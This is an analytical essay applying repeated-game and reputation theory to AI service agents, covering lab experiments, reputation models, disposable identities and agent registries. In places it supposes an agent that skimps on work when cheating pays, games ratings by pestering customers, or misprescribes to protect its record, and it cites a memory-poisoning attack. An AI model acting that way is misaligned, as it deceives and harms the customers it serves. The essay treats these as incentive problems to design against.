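Economists can set δ directly in a laboratory. After each round, the experimenter decides at random whether the same two people play again, and the players know the probability that they will. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from 15 papers that used the prisoner's dilemma in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. In this game, two people choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The data cover 157,170 choices by 2,415 people in 32 versions of the game. Dal Bó and Fréchette had worked on 40 per cent of the papers, but their main results also hold for other researchers' data.

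The threshold takes the same form as in the prepaid service. Cooperation can be worthwhile only when δ is at least g/(1 + g), where g is the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator divided by the gain from mutual cooperation. The agent's extra 6 is 1.5 times its honest profit of 4, so the threshold is again 1.5/2.5 = 0.6.

Most people in these experiments played many repeated games, each against a new partner. The table shows the share who cooperated in the first round.

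| Repeated game | δ below the threshold | δ at or above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| First | 34% | 51% |
| Seventh | 14% | 49% |
| Fifteenth | 17% | 53% |

People had to learn how much the future mattered. In experiments from 1978 and 1983, they played only one game at each probability of another round, and the probability had a weak, uneven effect on cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette used newer data to estimate what the 1978 experiment would have shown with more practice. They estimated that raising the chance of another round from 10.5 to 89.5 per cent would increase cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in the first game, and from 20 to 81 per cent by the fifteenth. An experiment that gives newcomers a single game can therefore understate how much the future matters to experienced players.

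Even with experience, only about half of the players cooperated when the future was valuable enough. Cooperation could be worthwhile in all three versions with δ = 0.875, yet 86 per cent of players cooperated in the seventh game of one version and no more than 35 per cent did in the other two. Those two had only 20 players each, but the wider data show the same unevenness. The condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two players who expect each other to defect both do best by defecting, however patient they are.

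The cost of misplaced trust explains part of the difference. Suppose the buyer in the prepaid service has the same δ as the agent and isn't sure whether the agent will cheat. At δ = 0.6, an honest agent is worth 10 to the buyer, and a cheating agent costs the buyer 10 before the buyer leaves, so the buyer should pay only if the chance of honesty is at least 50 per cent. At δ = 0.9, an honest agent is worth 40, and a 20 per cent chance is enough. A longer future therefore still helps after the agent's own condition is met, because it makes trust less risky for the other side.

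Dal Bó and Fréchette tested a similar condition, that cooperation be the better choice for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to defect throughout or to cooperate until someone defects. This requires δ to be at least (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ), where ℓ is the loss from cooperating with a defector. In the seventh game, 56 per cent cooperated when δ met this stricter condition and 16 per cent when it did not. Cooperation was still low in some versions that met it, and was high only where cooperating was a good choice even for quite pessimistic players.

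Random endings also seem to work better than fixed ones. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) found significantly more cooperation in games that ended at random than in games of known length with the same expected number of rounds. Jim Engle-Warnick and Robert Slonim found that players in trust games were more trusting and more trustworthy when the end was uncertain, once they had a lot of practice (in the last ten of 50 games). In a third study, contributions to a shared fund were no higher overall with random endings, although they fell more between the first and last rounds when people knew the end. Backward induction describes the last rounds of a fixed game quite well, but it wrongly predicts that people will refuse to cooperate from the beginning.

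Unlike firms and workers, players in these experiments could not choose their partners. *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2004) compared experimental markets where a third party enforced the agreed quality with markets where nobody did. With enforcement, most trades were one-off deals that began with a public offer, and people didn't mind whom they traded with. Without it, pairs formed long relationships, which buyers typically ended if they received poor quality, and the market came to resemble "a collection of bilateral trading islands". *Can Relational Contracts Survive Stochastic Interruptions?* (Linardi and Camerer, 2010) repeated the experiment with two different groups and found the same basic pattern, with high quality in private deals and low quality in public ones.

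In the successful relationships that Brown and colleagues observed, the two sides shared the gains generously and quality was high from the start. Generosity fits the theory because a well-paid supplier has more to lose. The early high quality fits less well with models in which trust starts small and grows as the relationship becomes more valuable. But relationships that began badly may have ended, which would leave only those that began well among the successes.

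### Promises that fail because they were unclear

Everything so far assumes that both sides know what the promise is. Gibbons and Henderson argue that a relational contract has to solve two problems, credibility and clarity. A promise is credible if the other side has reason to believe that the promiser will keep it, which the δ condition addresses. It is clear if both sides understand what keeping it would involve. A firm could in principle gain credibility overnight, for instance when its future profits rise, but clarity may take years of working together. Baker and colleagues avoid the common term "implicit contract" because it might suggest that such agreements are vague.

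A shared understanding can matter more than the size of the gains. In experiments described in MacLeod and Malcomson's 2023 paper, Jordi Brandts and Bentley MacLeod recommended a way of playing to both participants. When the recommended choices were stable, meaning that neither player could gain by changing only their own choice, people generally followed them, even if another stable outcome would have paid both more. In complicated games with several stages, many departed from the recommendation, although following it was in their interest. A profitable agreement can therefore fail because the two sides cannot work out together what it requires at each step.

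Lack of clarity can also make an honest agent start to cheat. Suppose the buyer of the prepaid service expects a follow-up call after each job, but the agent doesn't know the call is part of the deal. The buyer sometimes mistakes good work for a broken promise and leaves. Good work then protects less future profit, because the agent may lose the buyer anyway. At δ = 0.9, the agent has no reason to do good work once the buyer misjudges more than a third of good jobs. More patience would barely help, because even an agent that gave next month's profit full weight would start to skimp if the buyer misjudged more than four in ten.

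## When does a reputation keep an agent honest?

A buyer who comes only once cannot punish a bad job by staying away next month, but other buyers can if they hear about it. Suppose a different buyer approaches the prepaid agent each month, reads the record of every earlier job and refuses to pay if any of them was bad. An agent that skimps then loses 4 a month, as it would if it lost a regular customer, so the threshold for δ is again 0.6.

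A reputation keeps an agent honest only if most buyers read the record. If half of them don't, a cheating agent still collects 10 from every second buyer, or 5 a month on average. That is more than the 4 it would earn honestly, so no value of δ would keep it honest. If four in five buyers read the record, a cheating agent earns 2 a month, and the threshold for δ is 0.75.

An agent that serves many buyers at once has more to lose by cheating one of them. If it has ten buyers a month and all ten leave when it cheats one, it risks 40 a month for a gain of 6, so a δ of 0.13 is enough to deter it. But if the agent expects to lose all ten for cheating even one, it would do better to cheat all ten in the same month. It then gains 60, and the threshold returns to 0.6.

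So far, we have assumed that buyers refuse after a bad job without explaining why. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, point out that in the standard theory of repeated games, customers have no reason to infer anything from a good record either, because the remaining game is identical to the original however often the firm has worked hard. Economists fill this gap by supposing that buyers are unsure what type of seller they face. Most sellers care only about profit, but a few may always keep their word, and each good job makes it a little more likely that this seller is one of the few.

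### A small chance of an honest partner

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, applied this idea to a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. One player, Column, thinks the other, Row, is probably selfish, but there is a small chance that Row can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying Column's previous move. If a selfish Row ever departs from tit-for-tat, Column knows that Row is selfish, and by backward induction both players defect until the end. Row would get a higher payoff for one round but lose all the cooperation still to come. So a selfish Row keeps imitating tit-for-tat while enough rounds remain, and Column does better by cooperating too.

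The number of rounds that must remain depends on the chance of tit-for-tat and on the payoffs, but not on the length of the game. Suppose each player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection, and when only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator gets −1. If the chance of tit-for-tat is 10 per cent, the formula rules out defection while more than 73 rounds remain; at 1 per cent, the threshold is 703. Both figures apply to equilibria that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. The formula is far too cautious, as Kreps and colleagues acknowledge. Even if Row were certain to play tit-for-tat, the formula would allow for defection in any of the last ten rounds, although Column would actually defect only in the last.

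Row's reputation can survive even if Column knows that Row is selfish. As long as Row isn't sure that Column knows, Row keeps up the imitation, and Column goes along because Column benefits from cooperation too.

The same group of economists applied the idea to a chain store that faces a series of possible rivals, an example described in Wolitzky's *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (2024). Fighting a rival who enters the market costs the store more than accommodating it, so if everyone knows that the store cares only about profit, every rival enters and the store never fights. If there is a small chance that the store always fights, rivals stay out until near the end of the series. The store's reputation benefits the store at its rivals' expense, and the same could be true when a company says that its agent has a reputation to protect.

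In the prepaid service, a buyer gains 4 from good work and loses 10 from bad work, so the buyer pays only if the chance of good work is at least 10/14, or about 71 per cent. Suppose the service runs for exactly 100 months, each month brings a new buyer who sees the whole record, and the agent doesn't discount future money. Buyers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the agent always works honestly. Working back from the last month, as in the chain-store game, shows that even an agent that cares only about profit does good work for the first 86 months. From month 87 it sometimes does bad work, and the first bad job ends all trade.

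A service that lasted only twelve months would not start unless the first buyer thought the chance of an honest type was at least 1.8 per cent, because a selfish agent would have too little to gain from imitating an honest one for so short a time. If the buyer put the chance at 10 per cent, trade would begin and the agent would be reliable for the first five months.

These predictions depend on what buyers suspect. Wolitzky notes that a small chance that a store always accommodates its rivals would change nothing. In another model, Kreps and colleagues assumed a small chance that a player enjoys mutual cooperation, rather than a small chance that the player plays tit-for-tat. If only one of the two players might be this type, both defect throughout. If both might be, they can cooperate until near the end, but only if each expects the other to. MacLeod and Malcomson's complaint that nobody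 can observe the mix of types is therefore important.

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model in a laboratory, using a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, and concluded that the model predicts behaviour well. Their conclusion fits the experiments described earlier, where people cooperated at first and stopped near the end.

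### How many times can buyers refuse?

Without a known last month, players cannot reason backwards from the end, and many outcomes are possible. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, found a way to narrow the outcomes without calculating exactly how anyone behaves. They considered one long-lived player who faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and sees everything that happened before. If there is any chance that the long-lived player is committed to the conduct it would most like to promise, a sufficiently patient player earns almost as much as it would if everyone believed the promise.

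Their theorem requires both sides to move at the same time. So suppose the agent must do the work before it knows whether this month's buyer will pay, and later buyers can inspect the work whether or not this buyer pays, as with a baker who puts loaves in the window each morning. If the agent does good work and the buyer doesn't pay, the agent loses 6.

Suppose again that buyers start with a 1 per cent belief that the agent always does good work. Each time the agent does good work, Bayes' rule divides that belief by the probability buyers had given to good work. If they had thought good work 50 per cent likely, 1 per cent would become 2 per cent. A buyer refuses to pay only if they think the probability of good work is at most 10/14, or about 71 per cent, so each refusal followed by good work multiplies the belief by at least 14/10, or 1.4. After 13 such refusals, the belief is at least 0.01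 × 1.4¹³, or 79 per cent. This is above the 71 per cent threshold, so the next buyer pays and there cannot be a 14th refusal.

An agent that always does good work therefore faces at most 13 refusals, however pessimistic buyers are at the start. The worst case for the agent is that all 13 come first, when its profits count most. Its average monthly profit, with later months weighted by δ, is then

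−6(1 − δ¹³) + 4δ¹³.

The agent can always choose this course, so in any equilibrium it must earn at least what this course would yield. The table gives this minimum for different starting beliefs.

| Initial belief that the agent is always honest | Most refusals possible | Minimum average profit at δ = 0.9 | At δ = 0.99 | At δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | −0.7 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 1% | 13 | −3.5 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
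| 0.1% | 20 | −4.8 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| One in a million | 41 | −5.9 | 0.6 | 3.6 |

At δ = 0.99, an agent is guaranteed at least 2.8 of the possible 4, even though buyers start out 99 per cent sure that it isn't the honest type. At δ = 0.9, the guarantee is useless, because the agent could get 0 by never working. If buyers start with a 1 per cent belief that the agent is honest, the guaranteed minimum rises above zero only when δ is above about 0.96. This threshold is much stricter than the earlier one of 0.6 because it marks where a patient agent can force buyers to trust it, not just where honest trade becomes possible.

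The agent also has to stay in play through the refusals. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) examines games in which a player's actions can end play early and permanently, as when a successful currency attack brings down a central bank. Play may then end well before the opponents stop refusing. An owner who shuts down any agent that loses money for six months would do so before the fourteenth refusal.

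Outside information can also weaken the guarantee. Mailath and Samuelson describe a similar game in which, after each round, everyone receives a separate signal of the firm's true type, such as a leaked audit. If the signal is right more than about 78 per cent of the time, imitating an honest firm no longer guarantees a useful payoff.

### The agent may prefer to be slightly dishonest

The theorem guarantees the agent's profit but not its conduct. Wolitzky notes that an agent that can earn this much by always behaving well may be able to earn more with a different plan. Buyers pay as long as good work is at least 71 per cent likely, so an agent that could publicly bind itself to any policy would do good work on five jobs in seven and skimp on the other two. It would earn an average of 5.7 instead of 4, and the buyers' average gain would fall from 4 to nothing.

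*Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) studies sellers who differ only in how much good work costs them. None is honest by nature, and all are tempted to cheat. A patient seller can still benefit from a reputation for low costs. In its most profitable equilibrium, it alternates between building that reputation and exploiting it by cheating. Over time, sellers whose costs are neither the highest nor the lowest possible do good work just often enough to keep buyers willing to pay despite the cheating. Here, that would be five jobs in seven.

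### When nobody sees the work

In the original prepaid service, the buyer moves first and the agent does nothing if the buyer refuses, so a refusal produces no evidence about the agent. If every buyer refuses, the belief stays at 1 per cent and the agent cannot raise it. Mailath and Samuelson use an almost identical game to show that the guarantee disappears, because there is an equilibrium in which nobody buys and the firm earns 0, even if customers think the firm may be committed to high effort. Levine and Fudenberg had warned that their result needs modifying when the players do not move at the same time.

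(The 100-month service escaped this problem because backward induction settled what would follow a betrayal, namely no further trade. With no last month, other expectations can be self-consistent, including the expectation that nobody ever buys.)

Pei confirms that the seller's lowest equilibrium payoff in such a trust game is 0, and that adding a few committed sellers does not raise it. The problem is therefore hardest for newcomers to markets where customers pay in advance and rarely meet the same seller twice. A newcomer could overcome it by doing the first jobs free and letting others inspect them. Thirteen free jobs at 6 each would cost 78, or nearly 20 months of honest profit. An agent whose reward covers a single quarter would never make that investment, although its owner might want to.

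A single large partner can be harder to convince than many one-time buyers. A one-time buyer needs to know only whether the agent will do good work today, while a long-term partner must also consider how the agent will behave once the partner has committed. Wolitzky gives the example of a partner who suspects that the other side will cooperate until the partner starts to trust it, and then turn as hostile as it can. Good behaviour beforehand cannot refute this suspicion, because the suspicion predicts the same behaviour. The publisher who hesitated to depend on someone else's printing press had a similar worry.

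The guarantee returns under some conditions, for example if the partner observes the agent's actions with enough random noise. The agent's occasional bad results then show the partner how the agent behaves in situations that would otherwise never arise.

### Reputations that wear out

Noise does much less to keep an agent honest once it has a good reputation. Suppose good work succeeds 90 per cent of the time and skimped work 30 per cent, and buyers see only whether a job succeeded. One failure cuts buyers' confidence that the agent works honestly from 80 per cent to 36 per cent, but only from 99.9 per cent to 99.3 per cent. A profit-maximising agent with a spotless record will therefore skimp once, because a single failure would barely damage its reputation.

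But the same reasoning applies next time. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that if buyers see only noisy results, and the agent would not behave as promised in a one-off deal, then its small lapses almost surely end up revealing to buyers that it is an ordinary profit-seeker. With perfect monitoring, a reputation can last for ever, because a single lapse exposes the agent and buyers can stop trusting it at once.

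This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which concerns the profit the agent can expect at the start. By the time its reputation collapses, the agent may have earned so much that the later losses hardly matter to its overall profit. In an example from Mailath and Samuelson, a patient firm can expect an average profit of more than 1.75, compared with 2 for reliable high effort and 1 if customers never trusted it. Yet the firm will almost certainly end up making low effort permanently. This harms the customers who arrive late, but they have almost no weight in the calculation of the firm's profit.

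Bengt Holmström found a related decline in a model of managers' careers, which Mailath and Samuelson summarise. Neither the manager nor employers know how talented the manager is, and employers set wages based on their best guess. A young manager works harder than the immediate reward justifies, because good results raise that guess. As employers become surer of the manager's talent, new results change their opinion less, and the extra effort disappears. If employers averaged all past results, the latest result would make up half of their estimate after two years but only a twentieth after twenty.

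The manager neglects the market for the same reason that the agent neglected its prepaid buyer. Each already has what the effort was meant to earn, which for the manager is the market's good opinion, and that opinion is slow to change. So a customer may be locked in without having paid or invested anything, by being too confident to notice a decline.

One remedy is to keep customers uncertain about the firm's type. In Mailath and Samuelson's 2001 model, customers cannot tell a capable firm from an inept one that never makes an effort, and they respond only to their current belief about which type it is. If the firm's type never changes, a capable firm eventually convinces its customers and loses its reason to work hard. But if there is always some chance that an inept firm has replaced it without their knowing, customers never become fully convinced, and the capable firm can have a reason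 to work hard indefinitely, provided the cost of effort is low enough. Cripps and colleagues likewise conclude that a lasting reputation needs a continual source of new uncertainty.

Short memories can also keep reputation relevant, but the result is less attractive. Wolitzky describes a model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz in which customers see only recent conduct. Once an agent has behaved well long enough to clear its visible record, it immediately exploits its customers. Trust then rebuilds gradually until the agent exploits them again.

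Whether a reputation keeps an agent honest also depends on the kind of news that reaches customers. Simon Board and Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn modelled a firm that invests in quality while customers wait for news about its product. If the only news is an occasional breakthrough, such as a drug curing someone, the firm may invest while its reputation is low and stop once it is high. If the only news is an occasional breakdown, the pattern can reverse, with the firm investing to protect a high reputation but giving up once it is low. An owner who wants an agent to look after customers who already trust it should therefore make its failures public rather than rely on success stories.

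Pooling customers' experiences would help by removing much of the noise. A single buyer whose job fails can't tell bad luck from bad work. But if a thousand buyers share their results, about 100 failures point to good work and about 700 to skimping. Mailath and Samuelson note that a large population of customers who can see one another's results can infer the firm's effort and together punish the firm for skimping. This is much harder if each customer's experience stays private. A review site can pool experiences, as long as customers report honestly and the agent can't reopen under a new name.

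### When protecting a reputation does harm

Everything so far assumes that an agent improves its reputation by serving its customers well. In a model by Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki (2003), the agent has to serve them badly to improve its reputation. Mailath and Samuelson present a version with a doctor whose patients need either two aspirin a day or a heart transplant, with equal probability, and only the doctor can tell which. The doctor and the patient want the same thing, so a doctor who thought only about today's patient would always prescribe correctly.

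Now suppose there is a small chance that the doctor is a bad one who gives everyone a heart transplant. Future patients see which treatments the doctor has prescribed but not whether they were right. After a run of patients who needed transplants, a good doctor starts to look like the bad one, and one more transplant would drive all future patients away. So the good doctor prescribes aspirin even to a patient who needs a transplant, because that proves the doctor isn't the bad type.

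Suppose the right treatment gives the doctor and the patient a payoff of 4 each, and the wrong one gives them −10 each. Giving this patient the transplant they need earns the doctor 4 but ends the practice. Prescribing aspirin gives the doctor −10 now and 4 from every later patient, if the doctor then treats them all correctly. A doctor with δ above 0.78 therefore lies and prescribes aspirin, while a less patient doctor would give the transplant.

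Patients foresee this and stay away from a doctor whose record is close to the limit. That moves the limit closer, so the doctor has to start lying earlier, and patients stay away earlier still. If the doctor cares enough about the future, and patients would hire any doctor they knew to be good, the only equilibrium is one in which nobody ever hires the doctor. The practice would have done well if the doctor had not cared about the future.

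Customers or owners may see how often an AI agent recommends expensive repairs, refunds or medical tests, but not how often it was right. The agent could then face the same incentive to avoid the expensive option even when it is needed. Giving the agent a longer horizon would make the problem worse. Checking a sample of its recommendations afterwards and publishing how many were correct would help more, because a good agent could then recommend the expensive option without looking like a bad one.

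## Who carries the reputation when an agent can be copied, edited or replaced?

A buyer who reads an agent's record assumes that whatever did the earlier jobs will also do the next one. With a plumber this is nearly always true. But the owner of an AI agent can change its model and prompt and start a second copy under a new name, all within days, while the record buyers read stays the same.

*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that reputation cannot discipline language-model agents. It lists eight conditions that a reputation system needs. The agent being rated must persist over time, its past conduct must predict its future conduct, and it must deal with the same community repeatedly. Both sides must remember what happened, and outsiders must be able to observe it. A bad reputation must hurt the agent that has it, a new identity must be hard to get, and others must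 learn from seeing a cheat punished. People roughly meet these conditions because each of us has one body, which persists, can suffer and is hard to copy.

Hu and colleagues then describe four features of agents that break the conditions. First, an agent is a bundle of model, prompt, tools, memory and connecting code, and its owner can replace any part without changing the name. Second, a new prompt can make the model play a different character. In one experiment they cite, assigning a persona made a model's output up to six times as toxic. Third, the model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, so an agent can retain what it learns from punishment only in its current context and its stored notes, which operators can wipe and attackers can forge. One attack planted false memories with 98.2 per cent success using only ordinary queries. Fourth, an agent can be copied at almost no cost.

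Later evidence supports the point about parts. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), researchers transplanted either one agent's persona or its accumulated memory into another agent. Across twenty pairs, each kind of transplant moved the recipient's behaviour about 60 per cent of the way towards the donor's. A registry that tracked only the model would miss both changes. Giving an agent a memory does not fix its identity either. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) points out that the model reads its stored memory as more input, and its next answer can still depart from that record.

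An unscrupulous owner of the prepaid service could build a good record with a careful model and then substitute a cheap one that skimps. If buyers found out, the owner could drop the name and start again under a new one. A rival could copy the trusted agent, alter the copy and profit from the resemblance. Because software works fast, an agent could also complete thousands of trivial jobs in an afternoon, then use that record to win one large job and cheat on it.

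The argument is less convincing where it requires the agent itself to suffer. The earlier calculations required only that whoever chose the agent's conduct would lose more than 6 by cheating, and an owner who loses customers can lose that much. Because the agent's parts are easy to replace, the record is separate from the software, but the owner can also respond to a bad record by changing the prompt or the model the same day.

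Hu and colleagues anticipate this objection. They reply that companies have reputations without having bodies because shareholders lose wealth, executives face prosecution and employees lose their jobs. They accept that today's services have identifiable operators who can bear the consequences, but expect this accountability to weaken as agents delegate to other agents and the person at the end of the chain takes the blame for conduct they barely controlled. Accountability fails altogether for an agent with no owner, such as one that another agent created. They also address the suggestion that future models will learn from experience, answering that a model that keeps changing is harder to predict.

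These are good reasons not to rely on the reputation of a piece of software alone, but they apply much less to the reputation of an airline that uses the software to answer its customers. Hu and colleagues attribute the success of RepuNet, a reputation system for simulated groups of language-model agents, to stable identities and configurations and the absence of manipulation. The practical question is who could supply that stability outside a simulation.

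### What free names cost honest newcomers

Disposable names were a problem before AI agents. Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied them in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, with auction sites and online support groups in mind. In their model, a large population plays the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator gets −1. After each round, some players leave and the same number arrive. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but players can take a new name for free.

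If players trust newcomers, a cheat can collect 2 and return under a new name. Repeating this earns 2 every round instead of 1, so cooperation collapses. The players could instead agree to stop cooperating forever after a single defection by anyone. This would deter deliberate cheating, but in a large population somebody will soon defect by mistake, which would end cooperation for everyone.

Friedman and Resnick's solution is for newcomers to pay dues by cooperating with veterans in good standing, who sometimes defect against them. Suppose a tenth of the players leave each round, so the average stay is ten rounds. A veteran who cheats gains 1 now but has to return as a newcomer if still present next round. The expected dues cancel the gain if veterans defect against newcomers about 58 per cent of the time.

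Each of those defections cuts the pair's total payoff from 2 to 1, so the average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.95. In general the loss is α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round, so it rises to 11 per cent if a fifth leave. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can do significantly better when the population is large and players make occasional mistakes. Honest newcomers get lower payoffs even though no veteran in this equilibrium cheats on purpose.

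In the prepaid service, newcomers could bear the cost of starting out by offering a discount. This works like the expensive gift at the start of a relationship, except that the buyer gains everything the agent gives up, so nothing is wasted. At δ = 0.9, starting again has to cost the agent at least 6.67, so a newcomer could charge about 3.33 for its first job instead of 10. But the discount has to grow with the amount the agent could gain by cheating. For a job a hundred times larger, starting again would have to cost about 667, and a long record of small jobs would give the buyer little protection.

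An entry fee would have the same effect as the discount, but Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat can keep out a poor but honest participant. They propose a free alternative, a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A trusted intermediary gives each person one pseudonym for each market and refuses to issue a second. With a cryptographic technique called a blind signature, the intermediary can certify the pseudonym without learning which one the person uses. Others can then reasonably suspect anyone who lacks a certificate. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to apply the one-pseudonym limit to the people or companies behind them, because one owner can run any number of copies.

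### How someone about to leave can gain from protecting a name

*Corporate Culture And Economic Theory* (Kreps, 1990) separates the reputation from the person who earns it. Suppose each seller of the prepaid service works for only one month. They would all skimp, because each is in their last month. Now suppose that buyers trust a business name as long as nobody has cheated under it, and that the name's owner can sell it.

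A new seller buys the name for a price p. That month's customer sees a clean record and pays 10. The seller then either does good work and keeps 4, or skimps and keeps 10. The seller retires a month after buying the name and can resell it for p if its record is still clean, but nobody will pay for a name with a bad job on its record. Good work is therefore worth 4 + δp to the seller and skimping is worth 10, so the seller does good work if δp is at least 6.

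If newcomers compete for the name, they will bid its price up to what an honest owner can get from it, which is 4 now plus the resale price a month later. So p = 4 + δp, which gives p = 4/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9 the name sells for 40, and next month's sale is worth 36 today. The owner therefore gets 4 + 36 = 40 from good work, compared with 10 from skimping.

Substituting this price into the condition δp ≥ 6 gives 6 ≤ 4δ/(1 − δ), the same condition as for an agent that expects to serve the same buyer forever. The seller doesn't need to care about what happens after retirement, because the price the next owner pays reflects it.

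But the seller must personally receive the sale price, because an employee on a fixed wage would have no such reason to protect the name. Itoh (2016), in *A Retrospective*, describes the firm in Kreps's theory as an intangible name, which has a role only if the short-lived people who act under it have a stake in its reputation. Bad work must also come to light before the sale, just as a regular buyer has to notice it. And the name is valuable only while buyers trust it, because otherwise no newcomer will pay for it.

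Dishonest sellers can buy good names too. Tadelis (1999) showed in *What's in a Name?* that if customers cannot see a name change hands, no equilibrium exists in which only good sellers buy good names. For example, suppose half of all sellers always try, the rest never do, and only those who try ever succeed. If names can't be sold, every seller with a successful record is one who tries. But if half of the successful names belong to retiring sellers, who sell them to newcomers at random, a quarter of successful names end up with sellers who never try.

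Trade in names can still help, because it gives sellers a reason to work until they retire. In *The Market For Reputations As An Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2001), old and young sellers have equally strong incentives, since the old can sell their names. If customers could see the sales, the market for names might collapse, and old sellers would lose that incentive. However, *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names* (Deb, 2012) describes equilibria in which customers see a name change hands and still trust it, and competent firms can set themselves apart. Filipovich (2000), by contrast, found that in several model economies trade in names did not improve the quality of trade and could make it worse.

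### Organisations that nobody sells

An organisation can keep departing members honest without a sale if its members' careers overlap (Crémer, 1986, *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*).

In a hypothetical business with three partners, each stays for exactly three years, and every year one leaves and another joins. A year of hard work costs the partner who does it 6 and earns each of the three partners 4. The group earns 12 in total, but no partner would do the work just for their own 4. The partners could agree to work hard in their first two years but not in their third. If anyone broke the agreement, everyone would stop working hard from the next year on.

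A partner who keeps the agreement receives 2, 2 and 8 over the three years. One who shirks in the second year gains 2 that year but loses the 8 due in the third. So the partner works, despite having a fixed leaving date. The backward reasoning from a known last month cannot start, because the business has no last year. Crémer also found that giving the youngest workers the hardest tasks can be the best arrangement. *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (Kandori, 1992) proves that almost any mutually beneficial outcome is possible if people's careers and the overlaps between them are long enough.

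People do not seem to find these arrangements easily. Participants in *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment* (2001) failed to take advantage of the game's structure over time. *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) compared two-person organisations that replaced one member at a time with ones that replaced both at once. Newcomers to the overlapping organisations paid attention to what had happened before they arrived, but this did not raise cooperation substantially. Real organisations can help by telling newcomers what their colleagues expect of them, which Kreps regarded as a large part of corporate culture.

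### The agent, its deployer and its developer

In Kreps's example, the seller chooses how to behave and also receives the value of the name. With an AI agent, different parties can easily fill those two roles.

The agent's work affects the name, but the agent can't own the name or spend the proceeds of selling it. A designer could imitate the sale by adding the name's value to the agent's score at the end of the month. At δ = 0.9, an agent credited with 36 for handing over a clean name would get 40 from good work and 10 from skimping, even if its reward covered nothing after that month. But the credit would have to fall when the agent cheats. If it depended on the average customer rating, the agent might score higher by pestering happy customers for reviews.

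Crémer's arrangement is harder to reproduce with AI agents. A company could run an old and a new version side by side for a while, but the old version would have a reason to cooperate only if its reward depended on what the new one did next. Replacing every copy overnight would rule this out, because the two versions would never overlap.

The deployer, the company that puts the agent to work, fits Kreps's model best. It owns the name, picks the model and the prompt, and loses money when customers stop trusting it. It can change models and keep its reputation, as a restaurant keeps its name when the chef leaves. But a deployer that is about to close and has no buyer for its name is in the same position as the seller in a known last month. A deployer that does care about its name must also pass that concern on to the agent, because a score that counts only new buyers leaves out the 36.

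The developer of the underlying model also has a reputation to lose, potentially a very large one. Hu and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, which found that most of the agents it listed relied on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so many customers' experiences could count for or against the same developer. But a customer may not know which model answered, or whether a refusal to pay a refund came from the model or from the deployer's prompt. When customers can't tell whom to blame, their bad experiences do little to discipline the developer or the deployer.

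### What the registries keep a record of

Several groups are building public records for agents. The best known is ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain. According to Singh (2026), people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025. It has separate registries for agents' identities, clients' feedback and independent checks of the agents' work.

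In Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an agent's identity is a transferable token, so an owner can sell an established identity much as Kreps's seller does. RNWY, a company that offers non-transferable identities, promotes them as an extra layer of trust. Kreps's argument suggests that banning sales gives an owner who wants to leave the market less reason to keep the record clean. A sale of the token would be visible on the blockchain, but the owner could hide it by privately giving the buyer the password-like key that controls the token.

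Changing the software is easier still. Hu and colleagues point out that an ERC-8004 identity keeps its reputation when the operator swaps the implementation behind it. They make a similar complaint about NANDA, a proposed registry and index of agents that attaches trust to credentials and named addresses rather than to the software in use. Google's A2A protocol, which lets agents find and contact one another, relies on operators' own descriptions of their agents and deliberately hides how each agent works.

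Some newer designs make old evidence expire. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes a trust layer that discards earlier evidence and requires new checks when a provider changes the model behind a service. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) presents Cairn, in which agents leave traces of their experience for others to consult, and the traces fade with time. Fading limits how long an owner can benefit from a discontinued model's good work, but it also lets old betrayals be forgotten.

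| Design | What the record or credential attaches to | What happens when the owner changes the model |
|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 | A token that the owner holds | The record carries over |
| NANDA | Credentials and a named address | Trust carries over |
| The trust layer in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* | The advertised service and the model version behind it | Old evidence expires and new checks begin |
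| Configuration binding, which Hu and colleagues favour | The model, prompt, tools and memory | The reputation resets |

There is little evidence about actual use. RNWY's *ERC-8004* reports more than 24,000 registrations in the standard's first week on the main Ethereum network. That shows interest, but when identities are easy to create, the number of registrations is a poor measure of the number of owners. It also doesn't show whether buyers consult the records or whether the records predict good work.

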